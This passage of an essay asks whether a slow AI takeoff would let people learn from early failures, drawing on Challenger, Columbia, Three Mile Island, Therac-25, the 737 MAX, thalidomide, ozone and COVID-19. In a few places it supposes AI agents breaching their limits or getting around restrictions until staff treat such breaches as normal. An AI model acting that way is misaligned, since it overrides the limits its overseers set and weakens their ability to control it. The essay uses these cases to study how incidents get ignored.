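Most of these studies found that people or organisations changed something after a failure, but the change often faded. It was usually larger when the failure was costly or belonged to a type already known to cause accidents. The flood results did not show larger changes after costlier floods, and the transplant results did not show learning. Overall, the studies give some support to the idea that a slow takeoff would give people useful lessons, but AI differs from these fields in ways that make the lessons harder to learn.

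Launch organisations had hundreds of failures to learn from. A single AI company may have only a few serious control incidents, in which a capable AI agent significantly breaches its limits without anyone directing it to. Having so few incidents also makes it hard to tell whether a company has improved. A drop from four incidents one year to two the next could be chance. If nothing had changed and six incidents fell at random across the two years, the second year would have two or fewer about a third of the time.

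Rockets and reactors also change slowly, so a lesson from one failure often applies to the next launch or the next decade of operation. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and a lesson about the old model can become useless while people still remember it. But fast replacement also makes forgetting less of a problem. At the rate Madsen and Desai estimated for launches, a company would still have about 94% of its knowledge from a failure after six months. If concern about AI faded as slowly as demand for flood insurance does after a flood, it would last through several generations of models.

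A household that drops its flood insurance after nine years faces roughly the same risk as before the flood, but if people relax about AI after nine years, the risk may have grown much greater.

Finally, societies survived every accident in these records, whereas the worst AI accident could leave nobody able to improve the next system. Of 174 nuclear accidents, the costliest one accounted for about 60% of the total cost. If harm from AI is distributed similarly, developers could prevent nearly all incidents and still leave most of the expected harm.

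## Technologies whose early failures were explained away, and some that changed course

Accident statistics can show that an industry learned slowly, but we need case histories to see what its engineers and managers told one another in the meantime. Somebody had seen the fault before each of the five failures below. Investigators later recovered enough memos and test results to work out who knew, how they explained it and what it would have taken to act.

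### Challenger

NASA's space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, each built from stacked segments. At every joint between segments, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were meant to stop hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986 the rings in one joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the joint problem to 1977. NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected pressure to squeeze each joint shut, but a test that year showed the metal parts bending away from each other. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed, and the commission could not find a reply to either. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981,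 hot gas that nobody had expected to reach the rings burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring.

Engineers responded by working out how much damage a ring could survive. They calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Damage within that limit then counted as acceptable, although the margin was only about 5%. In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held, but gas burned it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint but then waived it for every flight that followed. The constraint was supposed to stop flights until someone solved the problem or showed that it would not recur.

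Mulloy believed a weak leak test had let a bad ring through, so NASA relied on a stronger test that forced air into the joint at higher pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty shielding the rings, and hot gas came through the holes. When NASA raised the pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, it was 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew the test could cause damage, but they wanted proof that each ring sealed.

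In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. The following month, Thiokol and NASA managers briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Five days before Challenger's launch, an entry in NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy told the commission that this was an error. Thiokol had requested the closure, and when the commission asked a Thiokol manager why he had proposed closing a problem he was still trying to solve, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

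One Thiokol supervisor thought that some of the best permanent fixes would take several years, during which NASA would have had to ground the shuttle or fly with the flaw. On the night before the launch, however, NASA had the much easier option of waiting for a warmer day. Florida was unusually cold, and the engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

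Thiokol had already tested how well the rings sprang back when the metal around them moved. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. The joints on Challenger were at about 31°F.

The managers did look for a link between cold and damage, but they compared only the flights on which rings between segments were damaged. Those flights took place at 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Damage occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

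If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.0033

That is about 1 in 300. It slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. In 1989 statisticians used records from 23 earlier launches to estimate that these joints had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The exact figures are uncertain because they had to extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found the data reassuring.

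In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and thought that careful work might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

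The shuttle flew 24 times without disaster before Challenger was lost, but this was only weak evidence that the managers were right about the risk and the engineers wrong. If the engineers were right that about 1 flight in 100 would end in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the managers were right that the risk was far lower, the chance was almost 100%. The safe record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' view. The damaged O-rings were much stronger evidence for the engineers' view.

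Gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman was especially scornful of this calculation. He compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. An engineer would say that the design had failed, even though the bridge was still standing. Some at NASA distrusted numerical estimates altogether. "Statistics don't count for anything," Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

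### How a fault becomes acceptable

Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident was a mistake that NASA, as an organisation, had helped to produce. She began her research expecting to find something like recklessness among managers, because the commission's report seemed to describe ordinary misconduct. In the archives, however, she found people who had mostly followed NASA's rules.

Vaughan called the process normalization of deviance. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes three patterns of information that made the damage look less alarming than it was:

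- **Mixed signals.** After a flight with damage came flights with little or none, so engineers thought that they had fixed the problem.
- **Weak signals.** An unusually bad result seemed to have an unusual cause. When rings suffered badly in January 1985, after record cold, people thought such weather was unlikely to return.
- **Routine signals.** Eventually damage happened so often that engineers expected it, and another damaged ring seemed to confirm that they understood the machine.

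NASA held a review before each flight where anyone could raise objections, but senior officials depended on the booster team for their information. If the team judged the damage acceptable, each higher level received that judgement with the evidence for it, and usually passed both upwards. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The people with the power to stop a launch cannot easily see how serious the problem is, even if nobody hides anything.

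Feynman compared launching the shuttle with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the second shuttle disaster, thought the comparison was possible only in hindsight. A Russian roulette player knows that the next shot may kill, but most people at NASA did not think they were taking that kind of risk.

The board is probably right about most of the managers, but hindsight can't be the whole explanation. Boisjoly predicted the disaster six months early, and Ray objected to the joint before the shuttle had flown. Vaughan's account is most useful for explaining why such warnings failed to convince people. By 1985, anyone who called the damage unacceptable also had to explain why NASA had accepted it so many times.

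An AI developer could also come to dismiss early warning signs without any employee breaking a rule. Its agents might get around a minor restriction with no bad result, and by the next review, staff might already consider that breach normal behavior for agents.

### Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 after insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit its wing. NASA had ignored a similar hit on Atlantis a few months before, and the fault went back much further.

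The space shuttle's original specification did not allow its fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-protection tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to approve the flight had they known this would happen. But Columbia landed safely, as did later flights with damaged tiles, and staff came to treat foam strikes as a source of routine repairs between missions. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* reports that NASA's head of mission safety and some of the astronauts worried about the tiles in the years after Challenger.

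The foam that doomed Columbia came from a part of the tank called the left bipod ramp. Investigators found that this ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the board told it to recheck its photographs. After the Atlantis flight in October 2002, photo analysts recommended a classification that would have forced NASA to deal with the problem before flying again. Managers instead asked for a report by 5 December, then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. Stopping flights would have threatened the schedule for the International Space Station, which NASA was under pressure to keep.

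Foam debris kept hitting the space shuttles, and every safe landing made it seem less important to NASA, even though, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board remarked, the longer the strikes continued, the more opportunity NASA had to notice the danger. The usual argument for a slow takeoff is that more time would likewise give people more opportunity to notice the dangers of AI.

NASA had reformed itself after Challenger, but the reforms did not prevent the loss of Columbia. It created a new safety office, but did not give it direct authority over the safety staff at each space centre, who were still funded by the activities they oversaw. Budget cuts later reduced the number of safety staff. Vaughan adds that the reforms themselves made people confident. NASA had changed so much that many staff thought it was a completely different organisation from the one that had launched Challenger,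 and some denied any parallel even while the board was publishing evidence of one.

### Three Mile Island

Sometimes people understand a fault and the remedy is easy, but nobody applies it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators saw the water level rise in one tank, thought the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply when they should have left it running. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed another valve to stop the leak. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, so it suffered no damage.

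Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw that the same mistake at full power could leave the core without enough water. In February 1978 he recommended new instructions for operators. A colleague in another department worried that keeping the emergency water on might cause a different problem, and the question went unanswered for months. By March 1979 the company had still not sent out the instructions.

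On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running at 97% power. A control room light showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They also cut the emergency water. The leak continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

Davis-Besse was a very clear near miss. It happened at a real plant, its cause was known, and a letter to operators might have prevented the later accident. People completed the first three of the five steps described at the beginning, then failed to act. Acting would have taken almost no effort, but nobody had the job of making sure the warning reached operators.

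### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, or AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died.

AECL had some reason for confidence, because it had taken parts of the software from an older machine, the Therac-20, which hospitals had used without known overdoses. But the Therac-20 had separate electrical and mechanical safeguards that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous, while the Therac-25 relied much more on software to do this. A physicist later found one of the fatal software faults in the Therac-20 as well, where it had only blown fuses, so the older machine's safe record was partly due to its safeguards. People could make the same mistake with AI if they removed human checks because a system had worked well while the checks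 were in place.

When a patient in Georgia suffered a burn in June 1985, AECL told the hospital that its machine could not have caused it. After an overdose in Ontario the next month, the company's engineers suspected a faulty switch, although they could not reproduce the accident. They changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A hospital in Washington State then reported another injury, and AECL replied that neither the machine nor operator error could have caused it. In March 1986, AECL told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, that it knew of no overdoses.

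After a second patient received an overdose in April, the Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated it himself. He and the machine's operator repeated exactly what she had done and found that if she corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, the machine could fire with the wrong settings. AECL began fixing this fault, but in January 1987 a different software error caused a patient's fatal overdose in Washington State.

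Each hospital had seen only one or two strange injuries, while AECL had heard about several and was in the best position to connect them. To act, it would have had to admit that its machine could injure people, add physical safeguards, and ask hospitals to stop using a machine that treated most of their patients safely. When AECL couldn't find a cause for the injuries, it treated that as evidence that the machine wasn't responsible. Anyone who cannot reproduce an AI agent's misbehaviour will be tempted to reason the same way.

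### Boeing 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off an automatic system called MCAS, which kept pushing the plane's nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew deal with it, and they landed safely. The next day, different pilots flew the same plane with the same fault. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

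The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not explain this crash away. It told pilots how to respond if the system misfired, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS misfired again, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

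At the average rate the FAA had estimated, the chance of another crash within four and a half months, the time between the two accidents, was about 11% to 17%. The real figure should have been lower, because the fleet was still small and pilots had new instructions. So that period might well have passed without a second crash, and few people would then have heard of the estimate. But a regulator that expects a crash every few years from a single known fault is accepting an extraordinary risk for passengers who know nothing about it.

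Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers had persuaded themselves that the risk was tiny. The FAA, by contrast, had a high estimate in writing and accepted the risk for a while, because grounding the plane would be very costly and a repair seemed close. This difference matters for AI because better measurement would have helped NASA much more than it would have helped the FAA. When regulators finally grounded the plane, US airlines could not fly it for about 20 months, and Boeing lost billions of dollars.

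### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. Doctors soon reported nerve damage, but the company played down their reports. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz then connected the drug to severe birth defects, and the Australian obstetrician William McBride raised the same suspicion. By the time Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, it had caused such defects in roughly 10,000 children around the world, many of whom died.

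The United States escaped most of this. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide there, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration. She thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. When she read about the nerve damage, she asked what the drug might do to a fetus. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she refused to assume it was safe without evidence.

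In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had passed a law that required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely because of high prices, and his bill was in trouble until thalidomide revived it. This also explains why the law concentrated on proving that drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was that it was dangerous. Legislators can act quickly after a shock when a bill has already been written, but the law will reflect the concerns of whoever wrote it.

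### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroyed ozone. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light, so less ozone would mean more skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them.

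Then the pressure eased. Industry found new uses for CFCs, and scientists' estimates of the danger fell. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut its estimate to 2–4%. The next year, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low values, but the agency's software had flagged them as possible errors.

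Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had published the measurements that settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The protocol committed countries to halving their use of the main CFCs, and later agreements required a complete phase-out. It helped that a few large companies made most of the CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

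Of the eight cases, ozone best supports the hope that people can act on a danger before it causes a disaster. Even so, people took 13 years to act, and they had that much time because ozone loss built up slowly.

### Reporting near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

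The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who reported their mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, since it knew aviation well and had no power to punish pilots. It removed names from the reports and sent warnings to the whole industry. People who want AI companies to report incidents often use this system as a model.

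Before the crash, one organisation had information that another needed but lacked. The reform fixed this problem, which would arise again in the nuclear industry between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. It also placed little burden on airlines or pilots. No airline had to ground a plane, and pilots who took part gained some legal protection.

### Comparing the cases

The table describes the situation people faced when they had to decide. That was before the disaster for the failures (before the second crash for the 737 MAX) and just before the reform for the other cases.

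| Case | Visible victims | Clear cause | Available substitute | Independent investigator | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | None | Partly | A warmer day; a new joint was years away | No | Low for one launch, very high for the fleet |
| Columbia | None | No | None ready | No | High |
| Three Mile Island | None | Yes | Better instructions | A regulator, which did not act in time | Very low |
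| Therac-25 | Yes, but at separate hospitals | No, until April 1986 | Other radiotherapy machines | A hospital physicist | High for the maker |
| 737 MAX | 189 deaths | Largely | Other aircraft | Yes | Very high |
| Thalidomide | Thousands of children | Yes | Other sedatives | Yes | Low, except for the makers |
| Ozone | None | Strong theory, then partial proof | Within several years | Yes | Moderate and falling |
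| Aviation reporting | 92 deaths | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Very low |

Visible victims do not explain why some technologies changed course and others did not. The 737 MAX kept flying after a crash killed 189 people, while governments agreed to cut CFCs without being able to name a single victim. A clear cause was not enough to prompt action either, as Davis-Besse shows. The cost of stopping seems to matter more, since all three reforms were fairly cheap for most of the people who had to agree to them. But cost does not explain every case, because the cheapest remedy in the table, a letter to reactor operators, was never sent.

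Independence may be the most promising difference between the cases where people acted on early failures and those where they explained them away. Kelsey, the ozone researchers and NASA's reporting staff could all follow the evidence without threatening their own employer's product. NASA's safety staff did not have that freedom, and AECL was investigating itself. But independence was not enough with the 737 MAX, since the FAA calculated the danger and still decided to wait.

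If these patterns hold for AI, the prospects for learning from early failures are mixed. AI developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, as Thiokol and AECL did about theirs. Stopping is expensive and becomes more so as more people depend on AI. A faulty model can usually be replaced, but the replacement may have been trained in much the same way.

### What hindsight leaves out

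However, the comparison is partly unfair, because the accounts of the failures end just before a disaster, while two of the three successes begin just after one. Thalidomide would be a sixth failure if its account ended in early 1961, when a company was dismissing reports of nerve damage. An account of Three Mile Island that began in April 1979 would describe an industry rewriting its procedures and retraining its operators. Only the ozone agreement and Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide were successes at the stage where the other cases failed, and the refusal was one reviewer's decision that protected only one country.

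There are also far too few cases. Even if each of the five columns contained only a yes or a no, there would be 32 possible combinations, so eight cases could fit many different theories. Someone could probably use the same eight to argue that public anger or good luck made the difference.

The worst problem with this evidence is that people study cases like Challenger because they ended in disaster. Managers made the same error the night before the Challenger launch, when they looked for a pattern among flights with damage and left out the undamaged ones. To find out whether organisations usually ignore warnings, researchers would also need to study the warnings that organisations heeded and the warnings that were wrong.

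Suppose engineers on a large project examine 1,000 faults, of which ten could destroy the vehicle. They write an alarming memo about eight of the ten, and also about 10% of the 990 harmless faults. Managers then receive 107 memos, of which only eight, or about 7%, describe a real danger. Suppose they fix seven of those eight and miss the last one, which causes a disaster. Investigators will find that a manager ignored a memo predicting it. The managers will look incompetent, although they dealt with nearly 90% of the real dangers they heard about.

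NASA did heed many warnings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the agency had stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracks in a metal part, because everyone could see how these might destroy a shuttle. Hardly anyone outside the space industry remembers those delays. Vaughan similarly argues that after Columbia was lost, people saw only where the reforms that followed Challenger had failed and overlooked the accidents they may have prevented.

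False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the US government feared a repeat of the 1918 flu and vaccinated about 45 million people against a new strain. The epidemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness, and the government stopped the programme. The programme became famous mainly because it went so badly. People rarely write about smaller false alarms, such as when an organisation delays a product for a month over a danger that turns out to be imaginary.

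These objections weaken claims about how often people ignore warnings much more than they weaken the account of how it happens. Thiokol's engineers did raise the amount of damage they would accept, and AECL did tell hospitals that its machine could not cause burns. An AI company can check whether it is doing either of these things without knowing how common they are. Before testing a model, it could write down what behaviour would make it stop, and then see whether it changes that limit when the behaviour appears.

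## The coronavirus pandemic as a comparison

The objection that people study only the failures applies less to the coronavirus pandemic than to Challenger or the Therac-25. Nearly every government faced the same danger within a few months, so researchers can compare governments that had already dealt with a similar virus with those that had not.

### Krakovna's comparison and its critics

Krakovna thought the pandemic had offered all the advantages people expect from a slow takeoff. SARS had given governments experience with a dangerous coronavirus in 2003. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* points out that Western governments also had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Agreement about the danger came late too, with people still calling the virus overblown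 in March 2020. Krakovna thought this boded badly for AI, because governments failed to prepare even though the preparations were cheap and epidemics are a familiar danger.

One reader objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus went from nothing to dominating everyone's lives in a few months, and people needed careful analysis to see that it was worse than seasonal flu. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the economy's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars.

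Krakovna accepted part of this. She had first compared the pandemic to a takeoff lasting months, and still thought the response during 2020 fitted that case best. She said a slow takeoff should be compared to how prepared governments were before 2020, after years of expert warnings and several smaller epidemics. She also doubted that obvious effects would settle the argument. If every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would worry more, while others would point out that their own robot wasn't trying to take over the world.

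Her reply is mostly convincing, but each of the smaller epidemics ended, and life went back to normal. AI systems would stay in use and keep improving. That might keep people more attentive to the danger, or it might lead them to treat AI's faults as routine, as NASA came to treat foam strikes on the space shuttle.

Another participant noted that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus but might be fast enough for AI. If infections double every four days, they grow about 32,000-fold in 60 days. An AI ability that doubles every four months grows by about 40% in the same time. The participant admitted, however, that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes institutions hurry.

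Countries also differed in how careful they were, as AI companies probably will. New Zealand could close its borders to protect its people from other countries' mistakes, but a careful AI company has no such protection from a careless competitor.

In a later note, Krakovna discussed government responses to the variants. The British government delayed a lockdown when the Alpha variant appeared, partly because it did not want to cancel Christmas. When Omicron arrived, Canada and the UK banned travel from some countries although the variant was already spreading at home. Still, she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. The travel bans are a reason for caution, since a quick response can still be useless.

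### Places that had been through SARS or MERS

Most Western countries had only a handful of SARS cases. If people learn from early failures, places with serious SARS outbreaks should have been better prepared for the coronavirus in 2020.

Some societies had clearly learned from earlier outbreaks. Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics after SARS, and on 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. After MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that laboratories could use unapproved tests in an emergency. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first COVID-19 case around 20 January 2020. South Korea authorised a commercial test on 4 February, while US regulators did not let most laboratories use their own tests until 29 February.

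The table compares nine places. The readiness ranks come from the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their preparations for epidemics and left out Taiwan and Hong Kong. The death rates are approximate and cover only confirmed deaths, which countries counted in different ways.

| Place | Earlier outbreak | Readiness rank, 2019 | Coronavirus deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
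|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 346 cases | Not ranked | Less than 1 |
| Hong Kong | SARS, 1,755 cases | Not ranked | 20 |
| South Korea | MERS, 186 cases | 9 | 18 |
| Canada | SARS, 251 cases | 5 | 410 |
| New Zealand | One SARS case | 35 | 5 |
| Japan | None | 21 | 27 |
| Australia | A few SARS cases | 4 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | A few cases of each | 2 | 1,100 |
| United States | SARS, 27 cases | 1 | 1,050 |

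Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea did very well. But New Zealand, Japan and Australia did about as well without a serious earlier outbreak, and Canada did far worse despite having had one. Geography could explain much of the difference, because most of the successful places are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed. Many people in East Asia were also used to wearing masks. Nine well-known examples are not enough to separate these causes. The test law and the flight checks came directly from experience with earlier outbreaks, which is decent evidence that some governments learned from them, but the examples are weak evidence about how many lives this saved.

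The table also casts doubt on formal measures of readiness, since the two countries ranked highest had the most deaths. British planners assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza. An opinion piece in Medical Xpress (2023) called this a flaw, but argued that policymakers should also have learned the nature of the new virus sooner. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the country seemed to be following the steps of biosecurity in reverse. South Korea had also prepared for a repeat of its last outbreak, but that outbreak happened to be caused by a coronavirus. Similarly, a company that has dealt with AI agents that hack may be well prepared for more hacking but poorly prepared for other dangers.

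Taiwan's preparations lasted longer than the demand for flood insurance in Gallagher's data. They still worked 16 years after SARS, when most people there had presumably stopped worrying about it. An office with staff and legal powers can keep doing its job after the public loses interest.

Hong Kong's early success against the virus contributed to its later deaths. It kept the virus out so well that many older people saw little reason to get vaccinated. When Omicron broke through in early 2022, most people over 80 had not had two doses, and two years of safety had done nothing to protect them against the new variant. More than 9,000 people died within a few months, or about 1,200 per million, a higher rate than the United Kingdom's for all of 2020. Complacency was not the only cause, because fear of side effects also kept people from getting vaccinated.

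### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, used the coronavirus pandemic to argue that a warning shot from AI would probably not change much. His main example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, but an accident could start a pandemic. Nobody has settled whether the coronavirus came from a laboratory, but Soares's argument does not depend on the answer, because the pandemic showed what an escaped virus could do.

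Soares had advised people in early 2021 to work on restricting this research as practice for AI. Governments fund much of it, few scientists want to do it, and no large industry would suffer from a ban. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is harder to follow. Despite a brave effort, Soares wrote, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments would not restrict the research after a pandemic that killed millions, he saw little reason to expect them to pass more difficult restrictions after an AI warning.

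Readers replied that this was only one case, and that a government can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one. How much one case should matter depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose someone thinks a government is equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive, and that a responsive government has a 60% chance of restricting the research within two years, while an unresponsive one has a 10% chance. If two years pass without restrictions, their estimate of the chance that the government is responsive should fall from 50% to about 31%.

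But two years may be too short for a fair test. One participant with experience of policy work said that campaigners normally expect a significant law to take six to ten years. If a responsive government had a 20% chance of acting within two years, and an unresponsive one had a 5% chance, the same failure would lower the estimate only to about 46%.

Another reader listed dangers that governments had handled well, saying they had fixed the millennium bug, helped secure nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and tracked asteroids. The American programme for the former Soviet Union helped deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads, and NASA has found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. However, nobody profited from the millennium bug, and no industry lobbies against tracking asteroids. A participant in a parallel discussion recalled a researcher's conclusion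 that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them.

The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better counterexample, because many governments might have wanted them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and could pressure allies that relied on them for protection. Also, a nuclear weapon does not earn its owner more money as it becomes more powerful.

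A defender of Soares said that these examples missed his point, which was that AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, not that governments always fail. The defender argued that relying on governments would require evidence that campaigners can get a government to do much better than usual, and that the pandemic had been a good chance to produce such evidence.

A British reader came away from the pandemic with the opposite impression, that influencing policy was easy and too few people were trying. The United Kingdom did publish a Biological Security Strategy in 2023. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security research group, called it an important step but said carrying it out would need sustained attention (Homeland Security News Wire, *OUR PICKS*).

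American campaigners had a harder time. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but none of that money remained when the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act. One participant thought that supporters of the funding had enough contacts to get it onto the agenda but not enough power to protect it from competing interests.

This suggests a weakness in Soares's comparison. He called gain-of-function research an easy test because few people would fight for it, but few voters had heard of it either. Governments often neglect cheap and uncontroversial precautions, just as Babcock & Wilcox failed to warn reactor operators about the valve. AI will have far stronger defenders than virus research does, but it may also frighten many more people.

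A very large disaster can also exhaust the people who should be learning from it. Peter (2025), in *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning*, asked whether the pandemic had gone on too long or become too political. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risk, answered that organisations working on global health security were busy trying to stop the spread and did not start looking beyond the pandemic until about mid-2021, largely because they lacked capacity. By then they had missed more than a year in which the public was paying attention.

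### Gain-of-function policy since 2025

One reader asked Soares whether restrictions within the next year would change his mind. They took almost four.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, then issued notices about terminating or suspending dangerous gain-of-function projects, listed in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The White House did not approve a permanent policy until 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced it eight days later and described it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition on such research.

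Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that, under the ban, federal agencies may not fund research on a biological agent, at home or abroad, if it meets two conditions. The first is that the research aims to produce, produces or carries a substantial risk of producing a listed outcome, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. The second is that the research could seriously harm society. If a project only might meet these conditions, an agency can still fund it after an independent government-wide body reviews it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

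Earlier American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on what an experiment might produce. This is a good example of learning a general lesson from a warning, because the next dangerous virus may not be on anyone's list. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, was pleased. He writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like the well-known ones that adapted bird flu, and any attempt to recreate the 1918 flu virus.

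Some scientists doubt that the policy makes people safer. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the microbiologists' society ASM, which argues that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. ASM would prefer spending on safer facilities and training. If ASM is right, the government has acted on the warning but left the country less prepared. The policy does exempt essential medical products, so its effect on preparedness depends largely on how officials apply the definition.

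The policy has other gaps. So far it affects only research with federal support, and a working group will consider what to do about private funding. Scientists must keep checking whether their own research falls under the rules, so people with an interest in the answer make the first judgement. The review body should help, but only with projects that reach it. Agencies had up to 120 days, until about mid-November 2026, to publish guidance. In August, NIH (2026) asked for comments on a draft biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards rather than only genetically altered material.

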